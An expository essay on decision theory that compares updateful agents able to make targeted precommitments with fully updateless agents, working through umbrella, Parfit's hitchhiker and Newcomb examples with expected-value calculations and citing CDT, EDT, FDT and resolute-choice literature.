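# Updateful agents with targeted precommitments as an alternative to full updatelessness

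## Updating, choosing a policy, and committing in advance

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose what to do. Most of it assumes that a good agent uses everything it knows. Such an agent, called updateful, revises its probabilities after each observation and picks the act with the highest expected value under the revised probabilities. An updateless agent instead uses its prior, the probabilities it held before the observations in question. It finds the policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, with the highest expected value under the prior, and follows that policy whatever it has since observed. Policy selection means choosing a whole policy at once, whereas an updateful agent chooses each act when the time comes to take it.

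The two designs act the same way on most problems. They differ when someone treats the agent according to what it would do, such as a predictor who forecasts its choice or a rival negotiator who adjusts to its plans. An agent that always makes the best of its present situation can then do worse on average than one that would sometimes choose otherwise. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, addresses this by no longer basing choices on updated beliefs. A more modest remedy keeps updating, but when the agent foresees such a situation, it takes a step beforehand that fixes its later action, even if it will then prefer another. This step is called a precommitment, and it is targeted if it covers only a described kind of situation. A hybrid agent is an updateful agent that can make targeted precommitments.

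An updateless agent does learn, so the word "updateless" is slightly misleading. Its policy can prescribe one act if the sky is cloudy and another if it is clear. But after making an observation, the agent does not re-evaluate its options using only the updated probabilities.

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an older vocabulary to sort agents by how their choices at different times fit together. A naive agent solves its problem afresh at each point and plans without fully allowing for its own changes of mind. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later choose and plans around that. A resolute agent updates its beliefs but carries out its earlier plan. The hybrid is in effect a sophisticated agent that can also bind itself in advance. When it foresees that it will later prefer an act it now wants to rule out, it has a reason to commit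 to not doing it. If it commits, it behaves resolutely in the situation the commitment covers and keeps re-optimising everywhere else.

### Causal or evidential, updateful or updateless

Three theories recur in the debate. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what the act would cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it judges an act by what it would expect on learning that it had performed the act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it chooses as if it set the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presents FDT to philosophers, bases this on logic, since two implementations of the same mathematical function must give the same result even if neither causally affects the other.

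Two examples from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) show how CDT, EDT and FDT differ. In the first, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. An FDT agent also cooperates, because she treats both choices as the result of the same reasoning.

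In the other example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT and FDT agents smoke. A textbook EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT argue, however, that an agent who already knows her own inclinations learns nothing more from the act and may as well smoke.

Neither example involves an observation that the agent might or might not update on. The disagreement is entirely about what to suppose when considering an act. Whether to evaluate acts using present knowledge or policies using the prior is a separate choice. In the interview *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Paul Christiano therefore objects to placing the theories on a spectrum from CDT through EDT to UDT. He prefers a box with two axes, so that a causal or evidential reasoner can be either updateful or updateless.

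FDT doesn't fit neatly into that category. In Carlsmith, Demski, Garrabrant and colleagues' *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of the funder Open Philanthropy, Garrabrant adds another axis, which is whether the agent identifies with one physical body or with the algorithm that the body runs. He takes FDT to be mostly about this axis. Demski says that FDT may or may not be updateless, while Bensinger recalls that its inventors meant it to be. We therefore can't tell how an agent treats what it has learned just from knowing that it is called an FDT agent. The hybrid design specifies only how the agent updates. The agent may reason causally or evidentially, and in a few cases this changes which commitments look worth making.

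### Why updating usually costs nothing

The agreement between the two designs on ordinary problems follows from a short piece of algebra. Let s stand for a state of the world, o for an observation, and P(s, o) for the prior probability of the two together. Write π(o) for the act that policy π assigns to o, and U(s, a) for the value of doing act a in state s. The prior value of the policy is

V(π) = Σₛ Σₒ P(s, o) · U(s, π(o)).

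Since P(s, o) equals P(o) · P(s | o), one can group the terms by observation:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · [ Σₛ P(s | o) · U(s, π(o)) ].

The bracket for an observation o depends on the policy only through the act the policy assigns to o. Changing that act leaves every other bracket unchanged, so the best policy maximises each bracket separately. The bracket for o is the expected value of the act under the probabilities the agent holds after updating on o, which is exactly what an updateful agent maximises when it observes o. The two designs must therefore choose the same acts, except possibly when acts tie or an observation has probability zero.

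The argument depends on two assumptions. The policy must not affect how probable the states and observations are, and the value of an act must depend only on the state and that act.

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.3, and the forecast is right 90% of the time, whether the day turns out wet or dry. Carrying the umbrella has utility −1 and getting wet has utility −10. A forecast of rain has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and given that forecast, the probability of rain is 0.27 / 0.34, about 0.79. A dry forecast has probability 0.66, and given that forecast, the probability of rain is 0.03 / 0.66, about 0.045. If an updateful walker hears a forecast of rain, she compares −1 for carrying the umbrella with about −7.9 for leaving it at home, so she carries it. After a dry forecast, she compares −1 with about −0.45 and leaves it at home.

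An updateless walker compares the four possible policies before hearing anything:

| Policy | Contribution of rain forecasts | Contribution of dry forecasts | Prior value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry only after a rain forecast | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Always carry | −0.34 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| Never carry | −2.70 | −0.30 | −3.00 |
| Carry only after a dry forecast | −2.70 | −0.66 | −3.36 |

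She picks the policy worth −0.64, which the updateful walker was already following. Each column of contributions contains only two different numbers, one for carrying and one for not carrying, and the best policy takes the better number from each column.

The algebra also shows why free information does no harm on problems of this kind. The walker can always choose to ignore the forecast, and the best policy that does so is worth −1, so the best policy overall is worth at least −1. Here the forecast is worth 0.36 to the walker.

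### When somebody responds to the policy

In an invented variation, an umbrella maker knows the walker's habits. When the forecast is rain, he pays a reward worth 2 to anyone who would also have carried an umbrella had the forecast been dry. Always carrying is now worth 0.34 × (−1 + 2) + 0.66 × (−1) = −0.32. Carrying only after a rain forecast earns no reward and is still worth −0.64.

The updateful walker nevertheless stays at −0.64. When she hears a dry forecast, taking the umbrella gives her −1 and leaving it gives an expected −0.45, so she leaves it. She can receive the reward only on days with a rainy forecast, so it doesn't affect her choice today. Her reasoning about that day is correct, but the contribution of rain forecasts to the sum now depends on what she would do after a dry one, so maximising each bracket separately no longer maximises the sum. U(s, π(o)) has become U(s, π(o),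 π), with the whole policy inside every term.

The example depends on the umbrella maker responding to the policy. If he only paid people for carrying umbrellas on the day, the payment would be one more consequence of the act, and the sum would separate as before. A version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes has the same structure. Demski points out in the *MIRI/OP exchange* that the predictor bases its choice on what the agent would do if she saw a full box, which is a fact about her policy, and that people used to thinking in terms of acts can easily conclude that the problem is not well defined.

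The designs can still agree when somebody responds to the policy. Carrying the umbrella on dry-forecast days lowers the walker's prior expected payoff by 0.36 before any reward, so the reward has to exceed 0.36 / 0.34, or about 1.06, for always carrying to be the better policy. If the umbrella maker misjudges people equally often in both directions, a reward of 2 makes always carrying better only when he is right more than about 76% of the time. Updating loses when somebody responds to the policy accurately enough and the response changes the payoff enough.

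### The case for committing only where needed

Advocates of the hybrid observe that these conditions seldom all hold. They think many everyday cases that look like prediction are ordinary cause and effect. For example, an applicant who resolves before an interview to be bold walks in confidently, and the interviewer responds to that confidence. An updateful agent can see the benefit of that resolution without any special theory.

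When the conditions do hold, the agent can often see this in advance. If the walker hears about the reward the evening before, she can bind herself to carry the umbrella whatever the forecast, and tell the umbrella maker. Reasoning updatefully that evening, she calculates that the commitment raises her expected value from −0.64 to −0.32, so she would give up as much as 0.32 to be able to make it. She then gets the same result as she would have from policy selection, without having to work out a policy for the rest of her life.

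An updateful agent can also tell which commitments are worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who gets two offers. The first would bind her to forgo a sure $1,000, and it comes before a predictor forecasts her choice and decides on that basis whether to leave her $1,000,000. The second would bind her not to smoke in the lesion case. She would eagerly accept the first, because it improves her chances of getting the $1,000,000, and reject the second, because it doesn't improve her chances of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that a predictor differs from a lesion in a way that matters for choice. Advocates of the hybrid can use it too, because the agent needs only causal reasoning to tell which offer is worth accepting.

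Nobody seems to have counted how often the troublesome situations occur, but Christiano gives some reason to think they are fairly common. His rule of thumb is to weigh both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that one would make it. For example, someone who has heard a secret may find that passing it on would do good today, but she would never have heard it had she been known for passing secrets on. Here people are responding to her policy in ordinary life. The situation is also about as foreseeable as such situations get, and concern for her reputation may bind her without any formal promise. The example therefore counts against the claim that such situations are rare, but not against the claim that they can be foreseen, which the hybrid needs more.

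### The objection from the later self

Defenders of updatelessness think that needing commitments is a sign of a problem in how an agent makes decisions. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* motivates the theory by dynamic inconsistency, meaning desires that conflict over time, and compares it to repeatedly pressing the snooze button. The evening before her walk, the walker wants to carry the umbrella the next day whatever the forecast. Once she sees a dry forecast, she wants to leave it behind. Her tastes haven't changed, yet she has to spend resources to prevent herself from acting on that later preference. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an advantage of FDT is that its followers don't need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

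The charge is fair but limited. A sophisticated agent avoids the crudest form of inconsistency, making a plan and then abandoning it, because it never plans on an act that it knows it will not perform. But it would still prefer to have been a different kind of agent for the occasion and, unlike an agent that acts on its prior, it may have to give something up to become one.

Updatelessness is uncomfortable in a different way. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) observes that when the updateless and updateful choices differ, making the updateless one means, to a first approximation, doing something bad by one's current lights. The walker with the dry forecast would accept a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.45, for the sake of a reward that she knows she will not get today. If she made a promise the evening before, she can cite it as her reason.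 If she heard of the umbrella maker only after the forecast, the reasons for committing in advance give her no such justification, but an updateless walker still carries the umbrella. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether this is admirable constancy or a waste of 0.55.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to make the dispute less contentious by treating it as a matter of cooperating with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory proper. This makes the updateless act easier to understand, but it doesn't settle how much an agent owes to a past self who knew less.

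An updateless agent also has to go back to the prior of some past self. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Demski asks which prior that should be, how much information it should include, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a sequence of half-coherent states of belief. A hybrid agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its prior for each commitment is whatever it believes when it commits.

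### Rational to do, wise to build, likely to emerge

Much of the argument conflates three questions that can have different answers: which choice is rational, what kind of agent people should build, and what kind of agent capable systems will become.

A causal decision theorist can hold that leaving the umbrella at home is the rational act on a dry-forecast day, and that the umbrella maker rewards people for being irrational. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, defenders of FDT reject the basis of this view, because they judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how well the agent fares with it. The umbrella example cannot settle which standard is right, because both sides accept all the numbers in it.

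Much of the disagreement over updatelessness disappears when the question is what kind of agent to build, and Christiano regards the dispute as largely semantic for this reason. He hopes that nobody would make an AI system that uses causal decision theory, and says that causal decision theorists would not recommend it either, given the consequences. This is consistent with their theory because a designer who fixes a machine's behaviour before it has observed anything is choosing a policy, and can choose it purely for what it will cause. The designer must still decide whether to fix the whole policy at that point or to build a machine that updates and makes its own commitments as occasions arise. That choice depends on how far she trusts the prior on which the fixed policy would be based.

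Arguments from success are weaker than they seem as a guide to what capable agents will become. A hybrid that commits in time earns what an updateless agent earns in the same case, so competition for resources would not favour either one there. The two differ only in cases that the hybrid missed or where somebody regrets a commitment. A hybrid also need not remain one. *Disentangling four motivations* describes an updateful agent that foresees more such problems than it can list and makes a blanket commitment at the earliest opportunity. This is a single promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in every future situation. The agent would then behave updatelessly towards everything it learned afterwards, but not towards what it already knew.

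### What a commitment has to get right

How a hybrid fares against policy selection in any given case comes down to four questions.

An agent can make a targeted precommitment only about a situation it has thought of, but it need not have thought the situation likely. The walker can prepare for an umbrella maker who she thinks has a one in a hundred chance of existing, if preparing takes little effort.

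A precommitment helps only if the agent makes it in time. The walker must commit before the forecast, because afterwards she no longer wants to. If the other party acts on a prediction, a causal reasoner must also commit before the prediction, since nothing she does later can influence it. An evidential reasoner may be able to commit a little later, because a late commitment can still be evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

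The walker might make the commitment binding by leaving a deposit with a friend, signing a contract, or staking a reputation they would hate to lose. People dispute whether a bare resolution is enough. In the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong post, one participant complains that a thought experiment against CDT works only by stipulating that the agent can't causally bind itself through any psychological act. People plainly differ in whether they can bind themselves this way, and machines presumably will too. If the benefit comes from another party's response, that party must also be able to tell that the agent is bound.

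A precommitment can leave an agent worse off if its terms are badly chosen. Suppose the walker promises to carry her umbrella every day, and the umbrella maker then goes out of business. She now gets −1, while an agent that had made no promise would get −0.64. She would have lost nothing if she had promised to carry it only while the reward was on offer, but to include that condition she would have had to think of the bankruptcy beforehand.

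## Parfit's hitchhiker: a foreseen prediction and how to bind oneself

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the story that decision theorists call Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver nearby stops. She offers him a large reward to take her home, but she can pay only after they arrive. She never does what she believes will be worse for her, and paying once she is home would be worse for her, so she knows she wouldn't do it. She also cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. The driver can tell that she wouldn't pay, and he leaves her in the desert.

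In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, has no way to enforce payment, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, quotes a version in which the driver is also perfectly selfish. The selfishness matters because a driver who would rescue anybody gives the traveller no reason to commit to paying.

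Most people feel that the traveller ought to pay the man who saved her life. If she would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame at cheating him, she will pay anyway and needs no commitment. The difficulty arises only if she cares about nothing here except her life and her money.

### Why she would refuse to pay

Once in town, a CDT agent reasons that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, so she keeps her $1,000. An EDT agent also refuses. Paying might have been evidence that the driver would stop for her, but she already knows that he did, so she expects paying only to leave her $1,000 poorer.

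*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a glass box only if she expects the agent, on seeing it full, to leave behind $1,000 in another glass box. The paper considers causal, evidential and functional reasoning, each with and without updating, for a total of six theories. Agents take the extra $1,000 under all three updateful theories and leave it under all three updateless ones. A traveller who reasons functionally but updates on having reached town would therefore refuse to pay, so a driver who foresees this would leave her in the desert.

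Refusing to pay in town harms her only beforehand, when the driver foresees it. Deciding at the roadside to pay would save her life, but Parfit argues that she cannot decide to do something she knows she will not do. If she can make the decision, she must already believe that she sometimes acts against her own interest.

### What a commitment is worth

Let p be the probability that the driver judges her correctly, whether or not she would pay. If she has committed to paying, he rescues her with probability p and she pays the fare, so her expected value is p × 999,000. If she hasn't, he rescues her only by mistake, and her expected value is (1 − p) × 1,000,000. The gain from committing is

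999,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p) = 1,999,000p − 1,000,000,

which is positive once p exceeds 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

| Driver's accuracy | Committed | Not committed | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 499,500 | 500,000 | −500 |
| 0.51 | 509,490 | 490,000 | 19,490 |
| 0.60 | 599,400 | 400,000 | 199,400 |
| 0.90 | 899,100 | 100,000 | 799,100 |
| 0.99 | 989,010 | 10,000 | 979,010 |

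For the glass boxes with a 99% accurate predictor, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives $990,010 with a commitment and $11,000 without. Every outcome is $1,000 better with the glass boxes than in the last row, so both figures are $1,000 higher and the gain from committing is the same.

A real driver need not be equally good at recognising honest and dishonest travellers. If he picks up a traveller who will pay with probability a, and one who won't with probability b, she gains 999,000a − 1,000,000b by committing to pay. Suppose he is soft-hearted and a poor judge of character, and picks up 99% of those who will pay and 98% of those who won't. Committing still gains her 9,010. The reference page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the similar point that the problem is important even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided the traveller values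 the change in her chance of survival at more than $1,000.

If the driver cannot see the commitment at all, a equals b and committing loses her 1,000a.

These figures apply once the driver has stopped. Before the journey, she has to multiply them by the chance that she will ever meet such a driver. If that chance is one in 10,000 and he is 90% accurate, being able to commit is worth about $80 to her. If the chance is one in a million, the ability is worth about 80 cents. A $50 device she has to buy in advance is worth having only if the chance is above about one in 16,000.

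If the hitchhiker can bind herself at the roadside, she need not have foreseen the situation or put any resources into doing so before the car pulls up. She still has time then because the driver hasn't yet decided. Other predictors may act sooner. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that anyone with access to an agent's original source code could create a problem that began in the agent's causal past.

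An updateless hitchhiker facing a 90% accurate driver averages the same 899,100 as a committed one, without buying a commitment device. Yudkowsky and Soares call reliance on ad hoc precommitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". How far this applies to the hitchhiker depends on what she uses to bind herself.

### Deposits, contracts, delegates and code

Before setting out, the traveller might leave $2,000 with a trustee who will give it to charity if she ever cheats a rescuer. In town, paying the driver loses her $1,000 and refusing loses her $2,000, so she pays. If the trustee would learn of only 80% of defaults, the deposit must exceed $1,250. The driver could confirm the deposit by looking at the receipt or telephoning the trustee. He also has to believe that the trustee won't relent, since after a default the traveller will beg for her money back and returning it would cost the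 trustee nothing.

The hitchhiker could also sign an enforceable contract, which relies on a court instead of a trustee. The contract gives her reason to pay if she expects the damages and legal costs of defaulting to exceed the fare, and the driver can read what she has signed. But he must also expect that suing her for $1,000 would be worth the trouble, and a court might doubt that someone dying of thirst agreed freely. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out contracts by stipulating that the driver cannot enforce payment.

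She could also have someone else make the payment. Suppose her bank already has irrevocable instructions to pay $1,000 to anyone who brings her in from the desert. The bank will pay even if she no longer wants it to, because it gains nothing by keeping her money for her. The driver can ask the bank to confirm the instructions. He should also ask whether she can cancel them by telephone, because if she can, she will do so as soon as she arrives.

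An artificial agent may be able to change its own code. To bind itself, it needs only to store a record of the commitment and add an instruction to consult that record before considering anything else. The commitment holds as long as the agent cannot, or will not, remove the instruction later. A driver who can read the code can check the commitment, provided he knows that the same code will run in town. Programs that can read each other's code can make contracts in the same way.

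Better evidence of a commitment can be worth a lot. If the driver recognises a committed traveller 90% of the time, a document that raises this to 99% is worth 89,910 to her at the roadside. A document that anybody can forge is worth much less, because it also makes the driver more likely to pick up travellers who won't pay.

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, warns that suitable precommitment devices may be hard to identify or obtain. This is a serious limitation in the desert, where a traveller without a telephone cannot set up a deposit or instruct her bank. She would need to have done so before she left.

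### Keeping a commitment without violating CDT

A CDT agent can use any of these devices without departing from her theory. At the roadside, binding herself causes the driver to take her, so she has a causal reason to do it. In town, she chooses only among the options she still has. If the bank pays automatically, she can't keep the money, and if she has left a deposit, paying the driver is the cheaper option. So a CDT agent who can bind herself needn't adopt a different decision theory for the rest of her life, and the verdict in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that a CDT agent "dies in the desert" applies only to one who can't.

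Yudkowsky and Soares object that an agent who follows CDT would, given the opportunity, modify herself to stop using it in future dilemmas. They report that some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. The objection is stronger against an agent that rewrites its code than against one that leaves a deposit, because a deposit changes what the traveller stands to lose but not how she chooses.

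### Whether resolve is enough

The easiest way for her to bind herself would be simply to resolve to pay, which she could do while the driver waits. He would have to judge her resolve from her face and her answers. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he asks whether she has really thought through what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think another in the city. If he knows her, he can also rely on her past conduct. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decision function to judging that agent by reputation.

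Her resolve needn't be perfect. Suppose she will keep her resolution with probability h, and the driver is 90% accurate about what she will do. Her expected gain is then h × 799,100. If the chance of ever meeting him is one in 10,000, a resolution that holds half the time is worth about $40 before the journey, and a device that always holds is worth about $80. A free resolution that holds half the time is therefore better than a perfect device that costs more than about $40.

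Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can have such resolve at all. A sophisticated agent knows that she would keep the money in town, so she can't carry out the plan "promise and then pay" and must choose among the plans that remain. Defenders of this approach accept that people make resolutions, but think that a rational agent always chooses afresh when the time comes. If they are right, it doesn't matter that a resolute agent would do better, because the better plan was never feasible.

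Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice, thinks that a plan can properly govern a later choice. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he requires the agent to be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. He argues that coordinating one's choices over time saves resources that one values at both times. For the traveller, these would include the trustee's fee. Uzan-Milofsky (2009), in *Shall We Be Resolute?*, attributes to McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier the view that agents who reason in this constrained way can gain from cooperation without paying for enforcement systems. Andreou suggests that if resolve can be rational, precommitment devices may be needlessly roundabout and useful only to agents who waver irrationally.

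Once in town, the traveller can agree that her plan was good and that it saved her the trustee's fee. But the only part of the plan left is paying $1,000. To justify paying, she must judge the plan as a whole, including the part that is over, and it isn't obvious why she should.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that she should, using an example with two farmers instead of a hitchhiker. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help he would gain nothing by returning it. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will help in return. To give that assurance, the farmer must believe that he will have sufficient reason to keep it. If he thinks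 rational people always do whatever is best for them from that moment on, he cannot believe this, so he harvests alone.

Gauthier concludes that this account of rationality is mistaken. He argues that a way of deliberating should be judged by all its effects on the agent's life, including the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends. On this view, deliberating in a way that lets the farmer give sincere assurances is rational because it improves his life, and the help he gives in return is rational too. The farmer has a reason to help because helping is part of the best course he could have chosen.

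He thinks people should honour an assurance if, and only if, when the time comes, they expect to do better by keeping it than if they had given none. Someone who offers $100 for an object the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if the object is worth it. But someone who rashly promises to attend a trivial meeting, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may stay away.

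On this test the traveller pays, since without her assurance she would have died in the desert. She would still have to pay if she had promised $5,000 when $1,000 would have been enough. But if she promised $1,000 and learns in town that a patrol just behind the driver would have taken her for nothing, she need not pay, because keeping the assurance would leave her $1,000 worse off than if she had given none. If she had given her bank irrevocable instructions, the money would be paid even in this case. An updateless traveller would have to consider whether allowing herself this exception made the driver less likely to take her.

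The main objection is that it may not be rational to act on a useful disposition. McClennen (2009) reports in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier had earlier argued that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. In the collection *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Parfit replies with examples in which it isn't rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to form. In a well-known case of this kind, a man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that a robber's threats have no effect on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

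Gauthier admits that an account of rationality can be formally consistent even if it allows rational deliberation to defeat itself, but he thinks an account that avoids this is better. Even if he is right that a resolute person reasons well, the traveller may still have a practical problem, because recognising this at the roadside might not make her resolute. She needs a reason to expect that she will pay, such as a record of keeping resolutions when she no longer wanted to.

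### Whether a resolute hybrid still updates

A hybrid that leaves a deposit remains updateful in the strict sense, because when she pays in town, paying has the best expected result given everything she then knows. A hybrid that relies on resolve may or may not be updateful in this sense, depending on how the resolve works.

If breaking her resolution to pay would cause the traveller more than $1,000 worth of shame, or make her lose a capacity for making resolutions that is worth more than that to her, her resolve works like a deposit and she pays for updateful reasons. Her resolve may instead leave her psychologically unable to refuse, much as a change of code would. In both cases she still follows CDT.

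With the kind of resolve that McClennen and Gauthier defend, by contrast, the traveller could keep the money and knows that keeping it would be better for her from now on, but she pays because paying was part of her plan. At that moment she isn't choosing updatefully, and if she is a causal decision theorist, she is violating CDT. If she relies on this kind of resolve, the hybrid design contains a small amount of updatelessness, limited to the situations her resolutions cover.

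The hybrid agent still differs from a fully updateless one, because she acts only on resolutions she has actually made. Suppose the driver finds her unconscious and judges from the letters in her bag whether she would repay a rescuer. If she has never made a resolution about rescuers, she would not pay once she was in town, so an accurate driver leaves her where she is. An updateless traveller would pay on waking up in town, because she would have committed to doing so had she thought of it, so the driver takes her. The hybrid could have been rescued too if she had resolved, before she set out, to repay anyone who rescued her.

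## Newcomb's problem: when the prediction came before the commitment

The traveller in the desert could bind herself while the driver was still deciding, but in Newcomb's problem the other party has decided before the agent chooses. A predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already forecast her choice, and he put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he expected her to one-box. His forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this, but not what he forecast for her.

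The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick found two seemingly valid ways of reasoning about it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the conflict as one between dominance, which favours an option that is better whatever the facts turn out to be, and maximising expected utility.

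An EDT agent expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 if she takes one box, and 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000 if she takes both. She therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. She has updated on everything she knows and needs no commitment. A CDT agent reasons that the $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't. Either way, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both.

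Schwarz defends the causal verdict, taking both boxes, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The simplest argument for it is that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. He thinks this rule applies only to what the agent controls at the moment of choice, and that she should treat her acts at other times like the acts of another agent. So even if a CDT agent wanted last week to be someone who would take one box today, she can still be right by her own theory to take both.

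If she hears of the predictor before he makes his prediction, she will want to commit to taking only one box. The commitment would cause him to fill that box, raising her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the commitment.

### What a CDT agent turns itself into

An artificial agent could bind itself by rewriting its code. Suppose a CDT program first learns on Monday that such predictors exist and that they base their forecasts on scans of its code. A rewrite on Monday changes what a scan on Tuesday finds, but not what a scan on Sunday found. The program therefore rewrites itself to check the date of the scan, and to take one box if the scan came after the rewrite and both if it came before.

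Soares and Fallenstein give the general rule in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. At any time t, CDT recommends that an agent rewrite itself so that from then on it does whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning at t. People on LessWrong call the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT". It does well in every problem of this kind that begins after t, but badly in those that began earlier.

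Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) is part of the background to this criticism. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently proposing the idea behind FDT, that an agent chooses the output of its algorithm. An agent that reasons this way has equally good reason to take one box whether the scan took place on Sunday or Tuesday, as long as the scan accurately predicted what the algorithm would do.

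Soares and Fallenstein show the same reversal in a program that is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the program can rewrite itself before it is copied, under CDT it should become a cooperator, because the copy will then cooperate too. If its first opportunity comes after the copying, under CDT neither program should rewrite itself, since doing so would not affect the other. The program has the same goals at both times, and only the effects it can still cause have changed.

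A hybrid can rewrite itself less thoroughly, because it needs only one rule for Newcomb problems. But if it reasons causally, its rule will contain the same exception for old scans. It will then average $11,000 with an accurate predictor who used an old scan, while an updateless FDT agent would average $990,000. After an old scan, the causal hybrid would pay up to $1,000 to avoid being bound to take one box.

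### When nobody will reveal the scan date

The program may never find out when the scan took place. In that case, it cannot apply a rule that depends on the date, so it must either commit to taking one box in all cases or leave itself free to take both.

Let r be the probability, when it commits, that the scan is still to come. If the scan is still to come, committing gains 990,000 − 11,000 = 979,000. If the scan has already happened, committing costs it the $1,000 in the transparent box. Its expected gain is

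979,000r − 1,000(1 − r) = 980,000r − 1,000,

which is positive when r exceeds 1,000 / 980,000, or about 0.1%. A CDT agent that thinks there is a one in 500 chance that the scan is still to come should therefore commit to one box.

If the predictor's accuracy is p, the smallest chance that justifies committing is 1 / (1,000 × (2p − 1)).

| Predictor's accuracy | Smallest chance that justifies committing | Expected gain if the chance is one half |
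| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.10% | $489,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.125% | $399,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.5% | $99,000 |
| 0.51 | 5% | $9,000 |
| 0.501 | 50% | $0 |

Waiting to commit still costs the agent money. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and equally likely to scan the agent's program on any of the next 100 days. Committing today raises the agent's expected payoff by $979,000, and each day of waiting lowers that gain by $9,800. If the agent waits until only one day is left and still doesn't know whether the scan has happened, the expected gain from committing is $8,800.

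The program earns more on average if it doesn't know the scan's date, though its own calculation leaves this benefit out. An accurate predictor who scanned the old code will have foreseen the rewrite. If the program commits to one box because it doesn't know the date, it finds the opaque box full 99% of the time even when the scan was old, so it averages $990,000. If the program will learn the date, it takes both boxes after an old scan. The predictor foresees this too, so the program averages only $11,000 in those cases. When old and new scans are equally likely, it averages $500,500 overall.

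Yet by causal reasoning, learning the date is worth $500 to the program, because half the time it would let the program collect an extra $1,000. The program would therefore pay up to $500 for information that leaves programs like it $489,500 poorer on average. A causal decision theorist can correctly reply that learning the date removes no money from any box, but a designer choosing which program to build would still want one that didn't ask for the date.

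### Committing after the forecast can do harm

An opportunity to commit can also hurt a causal reasoner if it comes too late. Schwarz discusses a case called Newcomb Insurance, in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

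| Plan | If he forecast one box | If he forecast both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so if she makes the choices one at a time, she will bet that he was right. Knowing this, she can take one box, confident that he foresaw it, and expect $125. The version of CDT that Schwarz prefers recommends taking one box.

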